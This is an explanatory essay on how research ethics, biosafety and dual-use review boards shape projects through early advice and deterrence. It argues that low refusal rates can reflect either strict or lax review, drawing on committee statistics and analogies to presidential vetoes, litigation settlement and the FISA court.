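# How research review boards influence projects before they decide: early advice, deterrence and the assessment of AI lab safety review

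## What research review boards do and how a project passes through them

A research review board is a body whose approval or opinion a project needs, or is expected by custom to seek, before it goes ahead. Hospitals, universities and funding agencies set up these boards to protect study participants, laboratory staff and the public. The best-known kind reviews medical research on people and dates from the 1960s. A board reads the study plan, may question the researcher, and then formally approves the study, requests revisions or refuses it.

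Research review boards rarely refuse a project. Some critics therefore call them useless, saying they approve work that would have gone ahead anyway. Others, many of them researchers who have applied to a board, call them oppressive, which would be hard to explain if boards only affected projects by refusing them. One explanation is that boards have their main effect earlier, both through informal advice that changes or ends projects and because researchers avoid whatever they expect a board to reject. The refusal rate (the share of submitted proposals that a board finally refuses) would then be a poor measure of a board's influence. The question of how much boards matter has recently spread beyond medicine and biology, because the companies that develop the most capable AI models now run their own safety reviews.

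### Three kinds of board

Medical ethics committees review research on people. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees (RECs) in Britain. Dove explains in *Research Ethics Review* that some countries require this review by law, while others rely on guidelines, policy or custom. The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. It is set out in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, and requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. British committees are larger. *How to approach a research ethics committee* (2006), a guide for psychiatrists, describes 12 to 18 members, a third of them lay people. An American board can approve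 a study, require changes or disapprove it, and it can later suspend an approval if the researcher breaks its conditions or if participants come to unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board hasn't approved. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, gives boards the same powers in the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*.

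Biosafety committees at research institutions review work with hazardous organisms and recombinant genetic material (DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made) for danger to laboratory staff, neighbours and the environment. In the United States their authority comes mostly from the funding terms of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. NIH (2026) describes its guidelines for this research as "a term and condition of award". NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of its grants policy, extends them to every such project at an institution that takes NIH support for this kind of work, including projects that NIH does not fund. Other institutions may follow them voluntarily. A committee has at least five members, two of them outsiders who represent the surrounding community. Its main task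 is to judge how secure the laboratory must be, on a containment scale from 1 to 4. The researcher proposes a level, the committee checks it along with the facilities and the training of staff, and riskier work may not begin without approval. Institutions with high-containment laboratories must also appoint a biosafety officer, who sits on the committee and must give researchers technical advice. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader policy to replace these guidelines, but it is a draft, and the comment period closed only in October.

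The third kind of board reviews dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Funders, journals and advisory committees do this review, under rules that vary widely in force. Medical ethics committees do not, because the Common Rule tells them to leave the long-range effects of applying new knowledge out of their weighing of risks. The American rules changed in July 2026 with the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could do serious damage to society. Before applying for federal money, researchers must judge whether their project meets or might meet that definition, and attest to the judgement in writing. If it might,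 an institutional committee of at least five experts analyses the risks and benefits with the researcher. A single national review body then makes a recommendation to the funder, which decides. Breaches can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to do the same, with a hint that ignoring this may count against them if they ever apply. Much of this system is new or not yet in place, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

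### One study from idea to start

In all three systems the researcher moves first, and a good deal can happen before a board sees anything. An invented study shows where.

A physician at an American teaching hospital suspects that a common sleeping pill leaves elderly patients confused. She plans to apply for a federal grant to run a trial on inpatients over 75. Half would take the pill, half would take a placebo, and all would give a blood sample every night.

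Review begins to shape the trial while she is still planning it. The patients she worries about most have dementia, and many of them cannot give informed consent. She has heard that the board is strict about such studies, so she leaves these patients out. This is deterrence, in which a researcher drops, avoids or alters a project because of the decision she expects from review or the burden she expects it to impose. She may well have misjudged the board. The Common Rule allows a legally authorized representative to consent on a patient's behalf and requires additional safeguards, and the board might have approved the fuller trial on those terms. If it would have, and if the fuller trial was worth doing, this is over-deterrence, and doctors will keep prescribing the pill to people with dementia without evidence of how it affects them.

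The physician then telephones the board's office for advice. An experienced staff member warns her that members will object to a dummy pill when a standard treatment exists, so she replaces it with an established programme of sleep care without drugs. Advice from a board, its staff or its members before a proposal is submitted is called pre-submission consultation. *How to approach a research ethics committee* urges applicants to learn the local arrangements early, and suggests asking the committee's administrator or a senior colleague who serves on a committee. Pre-review comes slightly later, when staff check a submitted proposal before the board meets. In this case, they find a missing form.

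The board meets and asks the researcher to take two blood samples instead of nightly ones, and to write a consent form that a tired 80-year-old can follow. (A British committee would give a provisional opinion at this stage and would invite her to the meeting, where the two sides can often agree changes on the spot.) She makes the changes and the board approves the trial. She may enrol patients only after the hospital has certified the approval to the funding agency.

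If the board had also asked for an independent monitor to watch for falls, and her grant could not cover one, she might have withdrawn the proposal or never answered the letter. The board might also have refused the study. An American board can do this only at a full meeting, because the one or two members who review low-risk studies by a faster route have all the board's powers except refusal. The board must give her written reasons and let her respond. In Britain she could appeal to another committee, or address the objections and resubmit, in which case the study may be approved some months after it was refused.

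That makes five points at which review can change a project. They differ greatly in the traces they leave.

| Point of influence | What an American medical ethics committee has on file |
|---|---|
| The researcher anticipates the board | Nothing |
| She asks for advice | Any letters or emails with the board; nothing of a conversation |
| She revises after comments | The changes the board required and its grounds for them |
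| She withdraws | The proposal, if the board had reviewed it, and the correspondence, which need not explain why she stopped |
| The board refuses | The vote, the reasons and the written notice to her |

Hardly any of these records are public. The Common Rule requires institutions to keep them but not to publish them. Biosafety committees are more open. NIH expects institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting held since June 1, 2025, so an outsider can in principle read what a committee asked for and what it turned down. But the minutes leave out earlier conversations with the biosafety officer unless someone brings them up at the meeting.

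Under the dual-use policy, the national review body is to report publicly each year on its recommendations. The policy also records a slightly earlier stage of a project, because the attestation puts a researcher's own early judgement in writing. The body may audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year. However, a researcher who redesigned an experiment to keep it outside the policy's definition files the same negative attestation as one whose work was never close to it.

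Someone who read only the file on the sleeping-pill trial would see a routine application with modest corrections. But the two decisions that did most to determine what the trial could find out, excluding patients with dementia and dropping the placebo, came before there was an application. Because the case is invented, it shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

### The claim in two strengths

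The weak form of the claim is that some projects change or end because of a board's early advice or because researchers anticipate its review, and that figures on formal decisions don't include these cases. One well-documented case would establish this for a given board, so the more interesting questions are how common such cases are and what kinds of project they involve.

The strong form of the claim is that early influence exceeds the effect of formal decisions. Early influence would easily exceed the effect of refusals alone, since there are so few, but requests for revision are formal decisions too, and it has to outweigh those as well. Withdrawals are hard to classify, because a researcher may withdraw over a demand the board has already made or over one she expects. Advice that improves a hundred consent forms and a refusal that stops one lethal trial also have no obvious common unit,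 so counting projects may give the opposite answer from counting harm.

A board's influence also depends on what would have happened to the project without review. The sleeping-pill trial would still have gone to scientific reviewers at the funding agency, and one of them might also have objected to the dummy pill. If so, the telephone call changed little except when the correction was made. The same reasoning applies to formal decisions, since a board may demand what a journal or an insurer would have demanded later.

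Neither form implies that the influence is good. A board that frightens researchers away from harmless and useful studies has plenty of early influence.

### Rival views

The oldest competing view is that review is a formality. Dove reports the complaint that ever longer forms breed a "tick-box mentality" among researchers and committee members, and quotes a law-review article's description of the fixation on consent paperwork as "the acme of self-defeating ritual compliance". If this view is right, early advice is mostly about paperwork. Researchers learn which template to use and which phrases boards like, then run the study they had already planned. Testing this view requires evidence of whether advice changes what happens to participants or only what the documents contain.

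Others think that review mostly obstructs harmless work. Dove also collects their complaints, which include delay, contradictory opinions from different committees, consent requirements that make no sense for a simple survey, and changes to research methods demanded by people with no training in them. These critics can accept even the strong form of the claim, but they would add that the unseen effect is mostly over-deterrence, so every study that quietly disappears strengthens the case against the boards. Dove disagrees and sees committees as regulators that can steward a project towards an ethical result, promoting research as well as acting as gatekeepers. The two sides disagree about which projects change, so counting the changed projects will not settle the dispute.

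The last rival explanation is that advice works only because the board can refuse a project. On this view, our physician gave up the dummy pill because the person on the telephone spoke for a board that could stop her. Early influence is then the power to refuse, used ahead of time, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is larger. A board might refuse nothing for ten years and still owe all its influence to that power. If the board lost the power, or researchers found out that it would never be used, the advice should soon lose its effect. Boards whose opinions aren't binding offer a natural test. If researchers take their advice as readily as a binding board's, something other than fear of refusal must be influencing them, perhaps respect for the adviser's knowledge or gratitude for a second opinion.

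## What medical ethics committees decide once a proposal is submitted

Ethics committees in England refused 4% of the drug trials they reviewed in the year to March 2026. The Health Research Authority, the public agency that runs these committees, reports this figure in its *Performance report* (2026) and calls it "consistent with our previous experience". Committees across the United Kingdom gave final opinions on 837 drug trials in 2025, according to the authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026), so a 4% refusal rate would mean about thirty refusals a year.

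Drug trials are a minority of the 3,607 new projects on which the committees gave opinions in 2025–26. The Health Research Authority's *What we did infographic 2025-26 long description* (2026) reports 3,607 applications and 3,557 approvals, but the difference of 50 cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate for all projects. Both totals mix ethics opinions with a separate check of legal compliance by the authority's staff, so the difference is not a count of refusals.

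Researchers elsewhere have counted outcomes in more detail, mostly by going through committees' files. For *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis (2005) sent trained assistants into the archives of 25 of France's 48 committees. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) gives national figures for Britain. The other counts each describe one institution, and some are by people connected to it. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* (Benfatto and Drago, 2021) covers a Sicilian committee with which Drago is affiliated, and *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) covers the two panels of the researchers' own faculty of tropical medicine in Bangkok. Cleaton-Jones cites an audit of the medical ethics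 committee at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026) took no part in the decisions they studied for *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

| Committees and years | Proposals | Approved unchanged | Changes requested | Withdrawn or lapsed | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, drug trials, 2025–26 | – | – | – | – | 4% | Health Research Authority |
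| Kyrgyzstan, one committee, 2018–22 | 138 | 55% | 45% | 1 proposal | 0 | Kudaibergenova and Jain |
| Italy, one committee, 2014–18 | 822 | 55% | 45% | – | 20 (2%) | Benfatto and Drago |
| Britain, full meetings, 2015 | – | 5% | 90% | – | 5% | Dixon-Woods and colleagues |
| Thailand, one faculty, 2010–13 | 278 | 15% | 83% | 14 (5%) | 2% of clinical studies, 1% of others | Adams and colleagues |
| South Africa, one committee, 2003 and 2007 | 1,180 | 21% | 72% | 2% | 5% | Cleaton-Jones |
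| France, 25 committees, 1994 | 1,040 | 31% of those approved | 69% of those approved | 48 (5%) | 16 (2%) | Decullier and colleagues |

A dash marks a missing figure. Some rows add up to more than 100% because their categories overlap. A Thai study could be returned for changes and then lapse. The Italian committee's two main groups already account for all 822 proposals, so its 20 refusals must be included in one of them. The French total excludes files that the law did not cover, that went missing or that belonged to another year.

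The refusal rate never rises above 5%, while the share approved unchanged ranges from 5% to 55%. Much of that spread comes from differences in local rules and record-keeping. The British 90% combines two decisions. In 71% of cases the committee gave a provisional opinion, which obliges the researcher to revise and resubmit, and in 19% it approved the study on minor conditions that it didn't need to check again. The Kyrgyz committee looks lenient partly because its secretary registers an application only when every document is complete and signed, so faults that other committees often raise in their letters are never recorded. The studies it reviewed were also simpler, as about 70% were observational and only four were clinical trials.

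Procedure can also change the stage at which refusals appear. Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that in 2015, 99.9% of British proposals with a provisional opinion won approval after the researcher revised them. The share was lower for drug trials in the Health Research Authority's annual report on English committees for 2023–24. Of 608 trials that received a provisional opinion, 574 (94%) later won approval, committees refused 27, and the remaining seven are unexplained. A change in procedure can explain the lower share without committees having become stricter. By 2023 a committee could give a drug trial only a provisional opinion at the first meeting, so that the applicant would get the final ethics decision together with the medicines regulator's. Refusals that a committee would once have issued at the first meeting therefore had to come later. The overall refusal rate stayed at 4 or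 5%, and for studies other than drug trials the share of provisional opinions in 2023–24 was 70%, almost the same as for all studies in 2015.

Committees usually ask for changes and then approve the proposal, so their early influence has to be compared mainly with the changes that these requests produce.

### Paperwork, consent and design

Some requests change only documents. The largest group at the Italian committee, 30% of revised proposals, concerned legal and administrative matters, mainly insurance certificates whose dates or numbers of participants didn't match the study plan. Benfatto and Drago say these raise no ethical concern. Other requests change what happens to people, such as who may join, how much blood they give or which treatment the control group receives. Requests to reword consent forms may or may not affect patients. A clearer form may lead a patient to decline a trial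 she would otherwise have joined, or she may sign it without reading it, as she would have signed the old one.

In Italy, paperwork and consent account for more revisions than study design does. Patient information and consent account for 28% of revised proposals and privacy for another 14%, while sample size, the study protocol, treatment and the criteria for including patients together make up 21%. The French committees gave more weight to consent. Of the 1,438 points on which they demanded changes, 46% concerned what patients were told or how they consented, and about 10% concerned legal requirements and insurance. Roughly a quarter concerned inclusion criteria, scientific grounding, sample size, aims or statistics.

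The Thai figures seem to contradict this. Among 65 clinical studies, the panels commented on methodology in 94%, on the specimens or data to be collected in 83%, and on sample size in 45%. But they also commented on consent in 94%. Adams and colleagues record every kind of issue that a study raised, whereas Benfatto and Drago assign each revised proposal one main issue. If a committee objected to a wrong date on an insurance certificate and to a sample too small to show anything, the Thai study would count both objections and the Italian study only one. The Italian method therefore probably understates how often committees look at design. However, the Thai methodology category also includes privacy, so its figure tends to overstate how often they do.

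A similar caution applies to a study that Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite. In it, 87% of applications that weren't approved at first review had faults such as missing information, procedural breaches, spelling mistakes or contradictions between documents. Minor faults didn't necessarily hold up all of these applications, because one with a spelling mistake could also propose a dangerous dose.

The time a problem takes to settle is a better guide to its difficulty. For protocols that a French committee sent back three or more times, legal points fell from fourth to ninth place among its reasons, while requests for more information on methods and statistics rose from eleventh to seventh. Researchers can usually supply a missing certificate within days, but a disagreement about method may require them to rethink the study.

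Decullier and colleagues also counted the changes that French investigators proposed after approval. Sample size accounted for 18% of the reasons, inclusion criteria for 16% and the timetable for 15%. Patient information accounted for 9%, compared with 28% of the points that committees had raised before approval. The committees had already corrected the patient information by the time of these amendments, so there was less left to fix. Researchers might still have neglected it without review, which would make consent the area where review makes the most difference, but this comparison can't establish that. The amendments do show that much of a study's design stays unsettled after approval.

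When a committee does object to a study's design, the objection can be fundamental. A sponsor asked the Italian committee to approve a trial in children with relapsing multiple sclerosis, in which one group would receive a placebo. Doctors already treated such children with established drugs, although these weren't licensed for that age group. The committee refused the trial because the placebo group would go without treatment, and recommended testing whether the new drug worked better than one already in use. The sponsor resubmitted the trial, and the committee refused it again. Counts of corrected consent forms don't measure decisions like this. But four in five of the studies this committee reviewed ran at several centres, and if this one did too, the refusal may have protected children in Sicily while others elsewhere received the placebo.

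### From a changed document to a safer participant

A requested change makes people safer only if the researcher revises the document, the staff follow the revised version, and the new practice carries less risk than the old one. Decision letters and committee files contain good information about the first condition but very little about the other two.

Some committee decisions protect patients almost directly. If a committee cuts nightly blood samples to two and the nurses comply, patients lose less blood. Changes to consent forms are much less certain to help, and the best-known American evidence is discouraging. In a 1978 study summarized in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum examined boards at 61 institutions and interviewed more than 2,000 researchers whose proposals those boards had reviewed. The boards had modified or asked for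 more information about half the projects, and the largest share of modifications concerned consent. Yet on average, the modified forms showed no statistically significant improvement in readability or completeness over the originals. The proposals date from 1974 and 1975, and boards may have improved since, but the study shows that a board can make many changes to consent forms without making them better.

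Between 96 and 99% of the board members and researchers Gray's team interviewed, in biomedicine and in the behavioural sciences, agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. The researchers' agreement carries some weight, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the boards and many complained about them in the same interviews. But "at least to some extent" is a weak claim, and the respondents were judging from experience without a comparison group.

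The number of requests can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. At the Italian committee, the share of proposals needing revision rose from 21% in 2014 to 57% in 2018, but the trials are unlikely to have become nearly three times as risky in four years. Sloppier applications, stricter insurance rules or a more meticulous secretary would have the same effect. The number can also fall for such reasons. After the European Union's data protection law came into force in May 2018, only 4 of the next 70 studies needed major revisions over personal data. Benfatto and Drago credit the harmonized rules. Patients' data may have been safer as a result, or researchers may just have learned what to write in their applications.

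Substantive changes can also have opposite effects on how many people are exposed to risk. A committee that asks for a larger sample exposes more people to any risks of the trial, but it may be right to do so, because a trial too small to answer its question exposes people for nothing. A request for a smaller sample reduces the number exposed, yet each request is counted as one comment on sample size.

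A board can also request many corrections and still miss the most important fault. In a 1982 study, which the National Academies also summarize, Goldman and Katz sent three protocols to American university boards. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The 22 boards that took part objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, though they disagreed about what was wrong with them, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The chair of one of the boards later replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job. If so, the experiment partly tested boards on a duty they didn't accept, but participants would still have entered studies whose results couldn't justify the risk.

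Kudaibergenova and Jain found similar gaps by reading the Kyrgyz committee's letters beside the protocols. Many protocols failed to explain how researchers would anonymize data or who would have access to it, and the committee often didn't ask. Its advice could also be vague, such as telling researchers to follow good international practice without naming a guideline. The committee's own rules required a lay member, but the records show none. Kudaibergenova and Jain judged the letters by their own standards, so another reader might have flagged different omissions, but a protocol that never mentions data storage is fairly clearly incomplete.

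Another letter in the same archive concerns a plan to interview health workers about their workplaces. Some of the researchers worked for the organizations under study. The committee asked the team to add a guarantee to the protocol that nobody would use the gaps they found to punish staff, and that results for individual organizations would not go to supervisory bodies. A coder could reasonably classify this as a correction to a document, but it might be the most important part of the study to a nurse deciding whether to admit that her ward skips a safety check. The decision letter can't show whether the guarantee protected her, because that depended on what the researchers and their employers did afterwards.

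Committees rarely visit the studies they approve. Each of the Thai panels picks a study it considers high-risk for an annual monitoring visit, so most approved studies go unvisited. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that measures like theirs mostly concern structure and process, and may not reflect a committee's effect on the practice of research. Better evidence would have to come from participants. Researchers could give the original and revised consent forms to different patients and test what each group understood, or compare injuries in trials that followed the original plan at one site and a revised plan at another.

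### Withdrawals

French researchers withdrew 48 proposals in 1994, three times as many as the committees refused. At the Thai faculty, too, more studies were withdrawn than refused, but the South African audit found the reverse. If most withdrawals were in effect refusals, the refusal rate would badly understate how many projects committees stop after submission.

Boards probably end some proposals without formally refusing them. In 1984 Chlebowski described a year's work by the board of an American teaching hospital, which handled 168 new protocols and disapproved none. It deferred 13 because the design seemed unlikely to answer the question, lay members thought the protections inadequate, or the consent form had major problems. Researchers resubmitted nine of the 13 and won approval, but dropped the other four. If the board's objections were the reason in all four cases, it ended 2.4% of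 the proposals it saw. The Kyrgyz committee also recorded no refusals, but one of the three studies it sent back for a full second review never returned.

A researcher has good reasons to withdraw a proposal rather than risk refusal. Withdrawal leaves no refusal on file, and nobody has to defend a decision. It also spares the committee an argument.

Other withdrawals have nothing to do with review. The Thai data are unusual in giving causes for all 14. Investigators withdrew six studies over financial support, a change of site or doubts about feasibility, and the committee closed the other eight after more than six months without a reply. Adams and colleagues treat the six as internal matters of the research teams, which is the natural reading for a lost grant or a new site. Doubts about feasibility are harder to classify, since a study may become unaffordable only because of a safeguard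 the committee asked for.

The eight lapsed studies are even harder to interpret. Scientists may have left the committee's letter unanswered because they found its demands impossible, or for an unrelated reason such as taking a job in another city. Long delays were common even among studies that went ahead, and Adams and colleagues attributed a few of the longest to the investigators' internal management.

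Because the reasons for withdrawals are uncertain, we can only estimate a range for the share of proposals that review stopped. The lower figure assumes that review caused none of the withdrawals, and the upper figure assumes that it caused all of them. The range is 1.5% to 6% for French committees in 1994 and 5% to 7% for the South African committee. Even the upper figures are small compared with the share of proposals that committees sent back for changes. They could still be too low, because a researcher may accept expensive conditions, receive approval and then never start the study, which would still be recorded as approved.

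British statistics don't allow even this rough calculation. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026) counts only proposals that received a final opinion, 3,990 across the United Kingdom in 2025. Proposals withdrawn before that point are missing from the total and from any refusal rate based on it. The seven unexplained drug trials of 2023–24 may include some withdrawals, or they may have been waiting for a decision when the year's figures closed.

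Committees could learn more by asking researchers why they withdrew, though researchers might not answer candidly. The date of withdrawal would help even if they didn't answer. A researcher who withdraws before the committee has sent any comments can't be responding to its demands, though she may be anticipating them. A withdrawal in the week after a critical letter is probably a response to it. The French count of 48 combines both kinds under "withdrawn before approval".

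## Why few refusals can mean either strong or weak review

Counts of refusals and withdrawals cover only the proposals that reach a board, and researchers decide which ones do. If researchers can guess what a board will reject, they have little reason to submit it, so even a very strict board may refuse few proposals, just as a board that objects to almost nothing will.

### The decision to submit

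Suppose an approved project is worth V to a researcher, she puts the chance of approval at p, and applying costs her c in forms, delay and possible embarrassment. She applies if

p × V > c

or, equivalently, if p is greater than c/V. Take weeks of work as the unit. If approval is worth 50 weeks to her and applying costs 10, she will apply at any chance above 20%. If approval is worth only 12 weeks, she needs to be more than 83% sure.

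The same arithmetic explains why she might change a project instead of dropping it. Say the original is worth 50 weeks and has a 60% chance of approval, while a more cautious version is worth 40 weeks and has a 95% chance. The original brings her 30 weeks on average and the cautious version 38, so she submits the cautious one. The physician who left patients with dementia out of her sleeping-pill trial made this kind of choice.

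The chance p is the researcher's own estimate for her project, and she acts on it even if it is wrong. If her plan is unusually risky, she has little reason to feel reassured by a board that refuses only 4% of proposals, because that rate covers only plans that researchers thought worth submitting.

The work of applying for approval can deter researchers even if the board never refuses a project. If a board approved everything, but only after six months of paperwork, researchers would still drop every project that wasn't worth the paperwork. Those would mostly be small projects, such as a student's survey, whether or not they were risky.

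This model leaves out requests for changes, which are the most common decision at many medical ethics committees. If a committee returns weak proposals with comments, researchers can submit one to get advice and have less reason to fear refusal. They may instead fear a burdensome condition, which would lower V.

### Three boards with nearly the same refusal rate

Suppose researchers in some field have 1,000 project ideas. A strict board would refuse 100 of them. Researchers foresee 90 of those refusals and drop the ideas, so the board receives 910 proposals and refuses 10. A lax board would refuse only 10 of the ideas, and researchers submit all 1,000. An intimidating board has the same standard as the strict one, but its reputation also scares researchers away from 45 harmless projects that it would have approved.

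| Board | Dropped ideas it would have refused | Dropped ideas it would have approved | Proposals submitted | Refused | Refusal rate | Projects stopped in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 0 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% | 100 |
| Lax | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Intimidating | 90 | 45 | 865 | 10 | 1.2% | 145 |

The strict board stops ten times as many projects as the lax one, yet their refusal rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The intimidating board's rate is slightly higher than the strict board's only because the 45 missing projects shrink the total. If those projects were worth doing, they are all cases of over-deterrence.

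In general, if researchers have N ideas, the board would refuse B of them, researchers foresee a share f of those refusals, and H harmless projects disappear as well, the refusal rate is

B(1 − f) / (N − Bf − H)

An outsider usually knows the refusal rate and the number of submissions, but not N, B, f or H. Even if the board's standard stays the same, the rate is very sensitive to f, the share of refusals that researchers foresee. If they foresaw only half of the strict board's refusals, it would refuse 50 proposals out of 950, or 5.3%. If they foresaw 99%, it would refuse one out of 901, or 0.1%.

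The 4% refusal rate for English drug trials, or 40 refusals per 1,000 submissions, could therefore mean very different things. If researchers foresaw none of the committees' objections, those 40 are everything the committees would have refused. If researchers foresaw 90% of the objections, they dropped another 360 ideas before submitting. The 90% in these examples is invented, so a defender of review boards who relies on a similar figure needs evidence for it.

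### Anticipated reactions, vetoes and lawsuits

The political scientist Carl Friedrich met the same problem in the 1930s. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this badly understated the public's influence, because officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to a move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to reverse their policy. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963).

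Friedrich argued that a person or group that has visibly forced at least one reversal probably influences many other decisions too. A board that has refused a few proposals can cite this rule as evidence of its wider influence, but a board that has never refused anything needs other evidence.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) uses the term "nondecision" for cases where a community's values, rules and power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue. Its example is a small American town whose school administrators had serious complaints. They knew that rural values prevailed there, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and nobody ever ruled against them. A researcher who never drafts a study because she knows what her board thinks of such studies is in much the same position.

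Bachrach and Baratz also point out that the side that appears powerful may be the one anticipating what the other will accept. A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will see them all pass, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a board might ask only for changes that researchers will readily make. Almost every researcher would then comply, and the board would look more influential than it is.

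Research on the American president's veto models this idea. Suppose policy is a point on a line, the current policy is at 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.25. He prefers anything between 0 and 0.5 to the current policy, so Congress passes a bill at 0.5 and he signs it. His power to veto has halved the change Congress wanted without his vetoing anything. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that vetoes shouldn't occur when each side knows what the other wants, and that their frequency therefore can't show how much power the veto gives.

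Presidents do veto bills, and this can happen in the model when Congress is uncertain about what the president wants. Suppose Congress can't tell whether his preferred policy is at 0.25 or 0.6. A president at 0.6 would sign a bill at 1, so Congress will pass that bill if it thinks he is at least as likely to be at 0.6 as at 0.25. If he is actually at 0.25, he vetoes it. Review boards could likewise refuse projects because researchers misjudge what the board will accept.

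Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. But the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress, which is when the two sides had most to fight over. A board's overall refusal rate could similarly hide a much higher rate for dangerous trials if it pools them with simple questionnaires.

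Lawyers came to the problem through settlements. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which lawsuits reach trial. In their model, the two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than

(C − S) / J

where C is what a trial would cost both sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the damages at stake. If the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost $30,000 more than a settlement, the estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points. A plaintiff who puts her chance at 80% will go to trial against a defendant who puts it at 40%. If they say 95% and 90%, they settle. Clear cases therefore mostly disappear, and courts see the doubtful ones. From this Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, whatever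 the law was, as long as both sides had equal amounts at stake. They also thought that nobody could infer much about the law from how often plaintiffs win.

The evidence supports the general idea better than these two predictions. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) describes a study in which experts reviewed the files of malpractice claims, including settled ones. Only 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so the claims that reached trial were not representative. But most studies find that plaintiffs don't win half of their trials. Researchers also found that workers won a smaller share of discrimination trials in recessions, when those who can't find new jobs probably bring weaker cases. If selection were complete, the share would have stayed the same.

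Priest and Klein thought that about 99% of disputes settled, which implies that both sides predict outcomes very accurately. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, which is a good reason to doubt the 90% foresight in the worked example. The lower figure is also a reason not to ignore refusal rates altogether, because if researchers' foresight is limited, a change in the mix of projects should change the refusal rate.

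### A court that almost never refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is closer to a review board than an ordinary court is. It decides in secret whether American agencies may conduct intelligence surveillance, and it normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied 11 of 33,900 requests, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that the court's approval rate of nearly 100% doesn't show that it is a rubber stamp. Requests take time, and lawyers who must face the same judges again don't want to embarrass themselves with hopeless ones. After so many requests, the government also knows the court very well. It can't settle a clear case as the parties to a lawsuit can, and must apply to get what it wants. It therefore submits the requests it is sure to win and holds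 back those it would probably lose. This explains why the approval rate is far above the roughly 50% that Priest and Klein expected in litigated cases.

The court's procedure makes its decisions even easier to predict. Its staff lawyers analyse each draft request, a judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass that view on to the government before it files the final version. The government can then strengthen the request or drop it. The presiding judge reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months in 2013. A former chief judge said in 2026 that the court frequently makes agencies modify their requests, according to *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026).

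Judges have an obvious interest in describing their court this way, but if the 24.4% figure is right, the court isn't approving every request unread. It might still have approved those requests without the changes. Even if it would have refused them all, more than three-quarters of requests still passed unaltered, as Clarke notes.

Clarke also compares the court with others that hear only one side. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for wiretaps in criminal investigations between 1968 and 2012. The similar rates fit the idea that applicants adjust to whatever standard they face, but lax judges in both kinds of case would also produce them. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible but replies that critics should then object to one-sided proceedings in general.

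### Can the argument excuse any board?

A defender of review boards can use this reasoning to explain any refusal rate. If a board refuses many proposals, the defender can say it is vigilant, and if it refuses few or none, that researchers have learned its standards. Reform doesn't give critics a test either, because Clarke argues that the government might still win every case in a court that had satisfied its fiercest critics. A board that meets twice a year and approves whatever it is given could offer the same explanation as a strict board, and its members would have good reason to believe it.

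Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, similarly argued that Bachrach and Baratz had never made the nondecision into a useful tool of analysis, and that they confused covert control with a community's general bias. The second point matters for research boards. Most scientists would not propose infecting children with a dangerous disease even if no board existed. If we count every unthinkable experiment as deterred, we credit the board with restraint that comes from the profession's own morals.

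I think a low refusal rate doesn't prove that review is weak, because researchers may have dropped or changed projects before the board decided. But that possibility doesn't show that review is strong either. Anyone who claims that it is strong needs to give examples of such projects.

A low refusal rate may even count slightly against a board. Suppose someone thinks a board is equally likely to be strict or idle. She expects an idle board always to have a low refusal rate, but a strict one to have a low rate only half the time, because researchers often misjudge what it will approve. If she learns that the rate is low, she should think the board is twice as likely to be idle as strict. This is weak evidence, and one well-documented case of a researcher abandoning a dangerous project because of the board could outweigh it.

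Bachrach and Baratz had already answered the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but said that the grievance behind it and the pressures that keep people quiet can be observed. The researchers who studied the town recorded the school administrators' complaints. Scientists can likewise say what they gave up and why, although their explanations may be self-serving.

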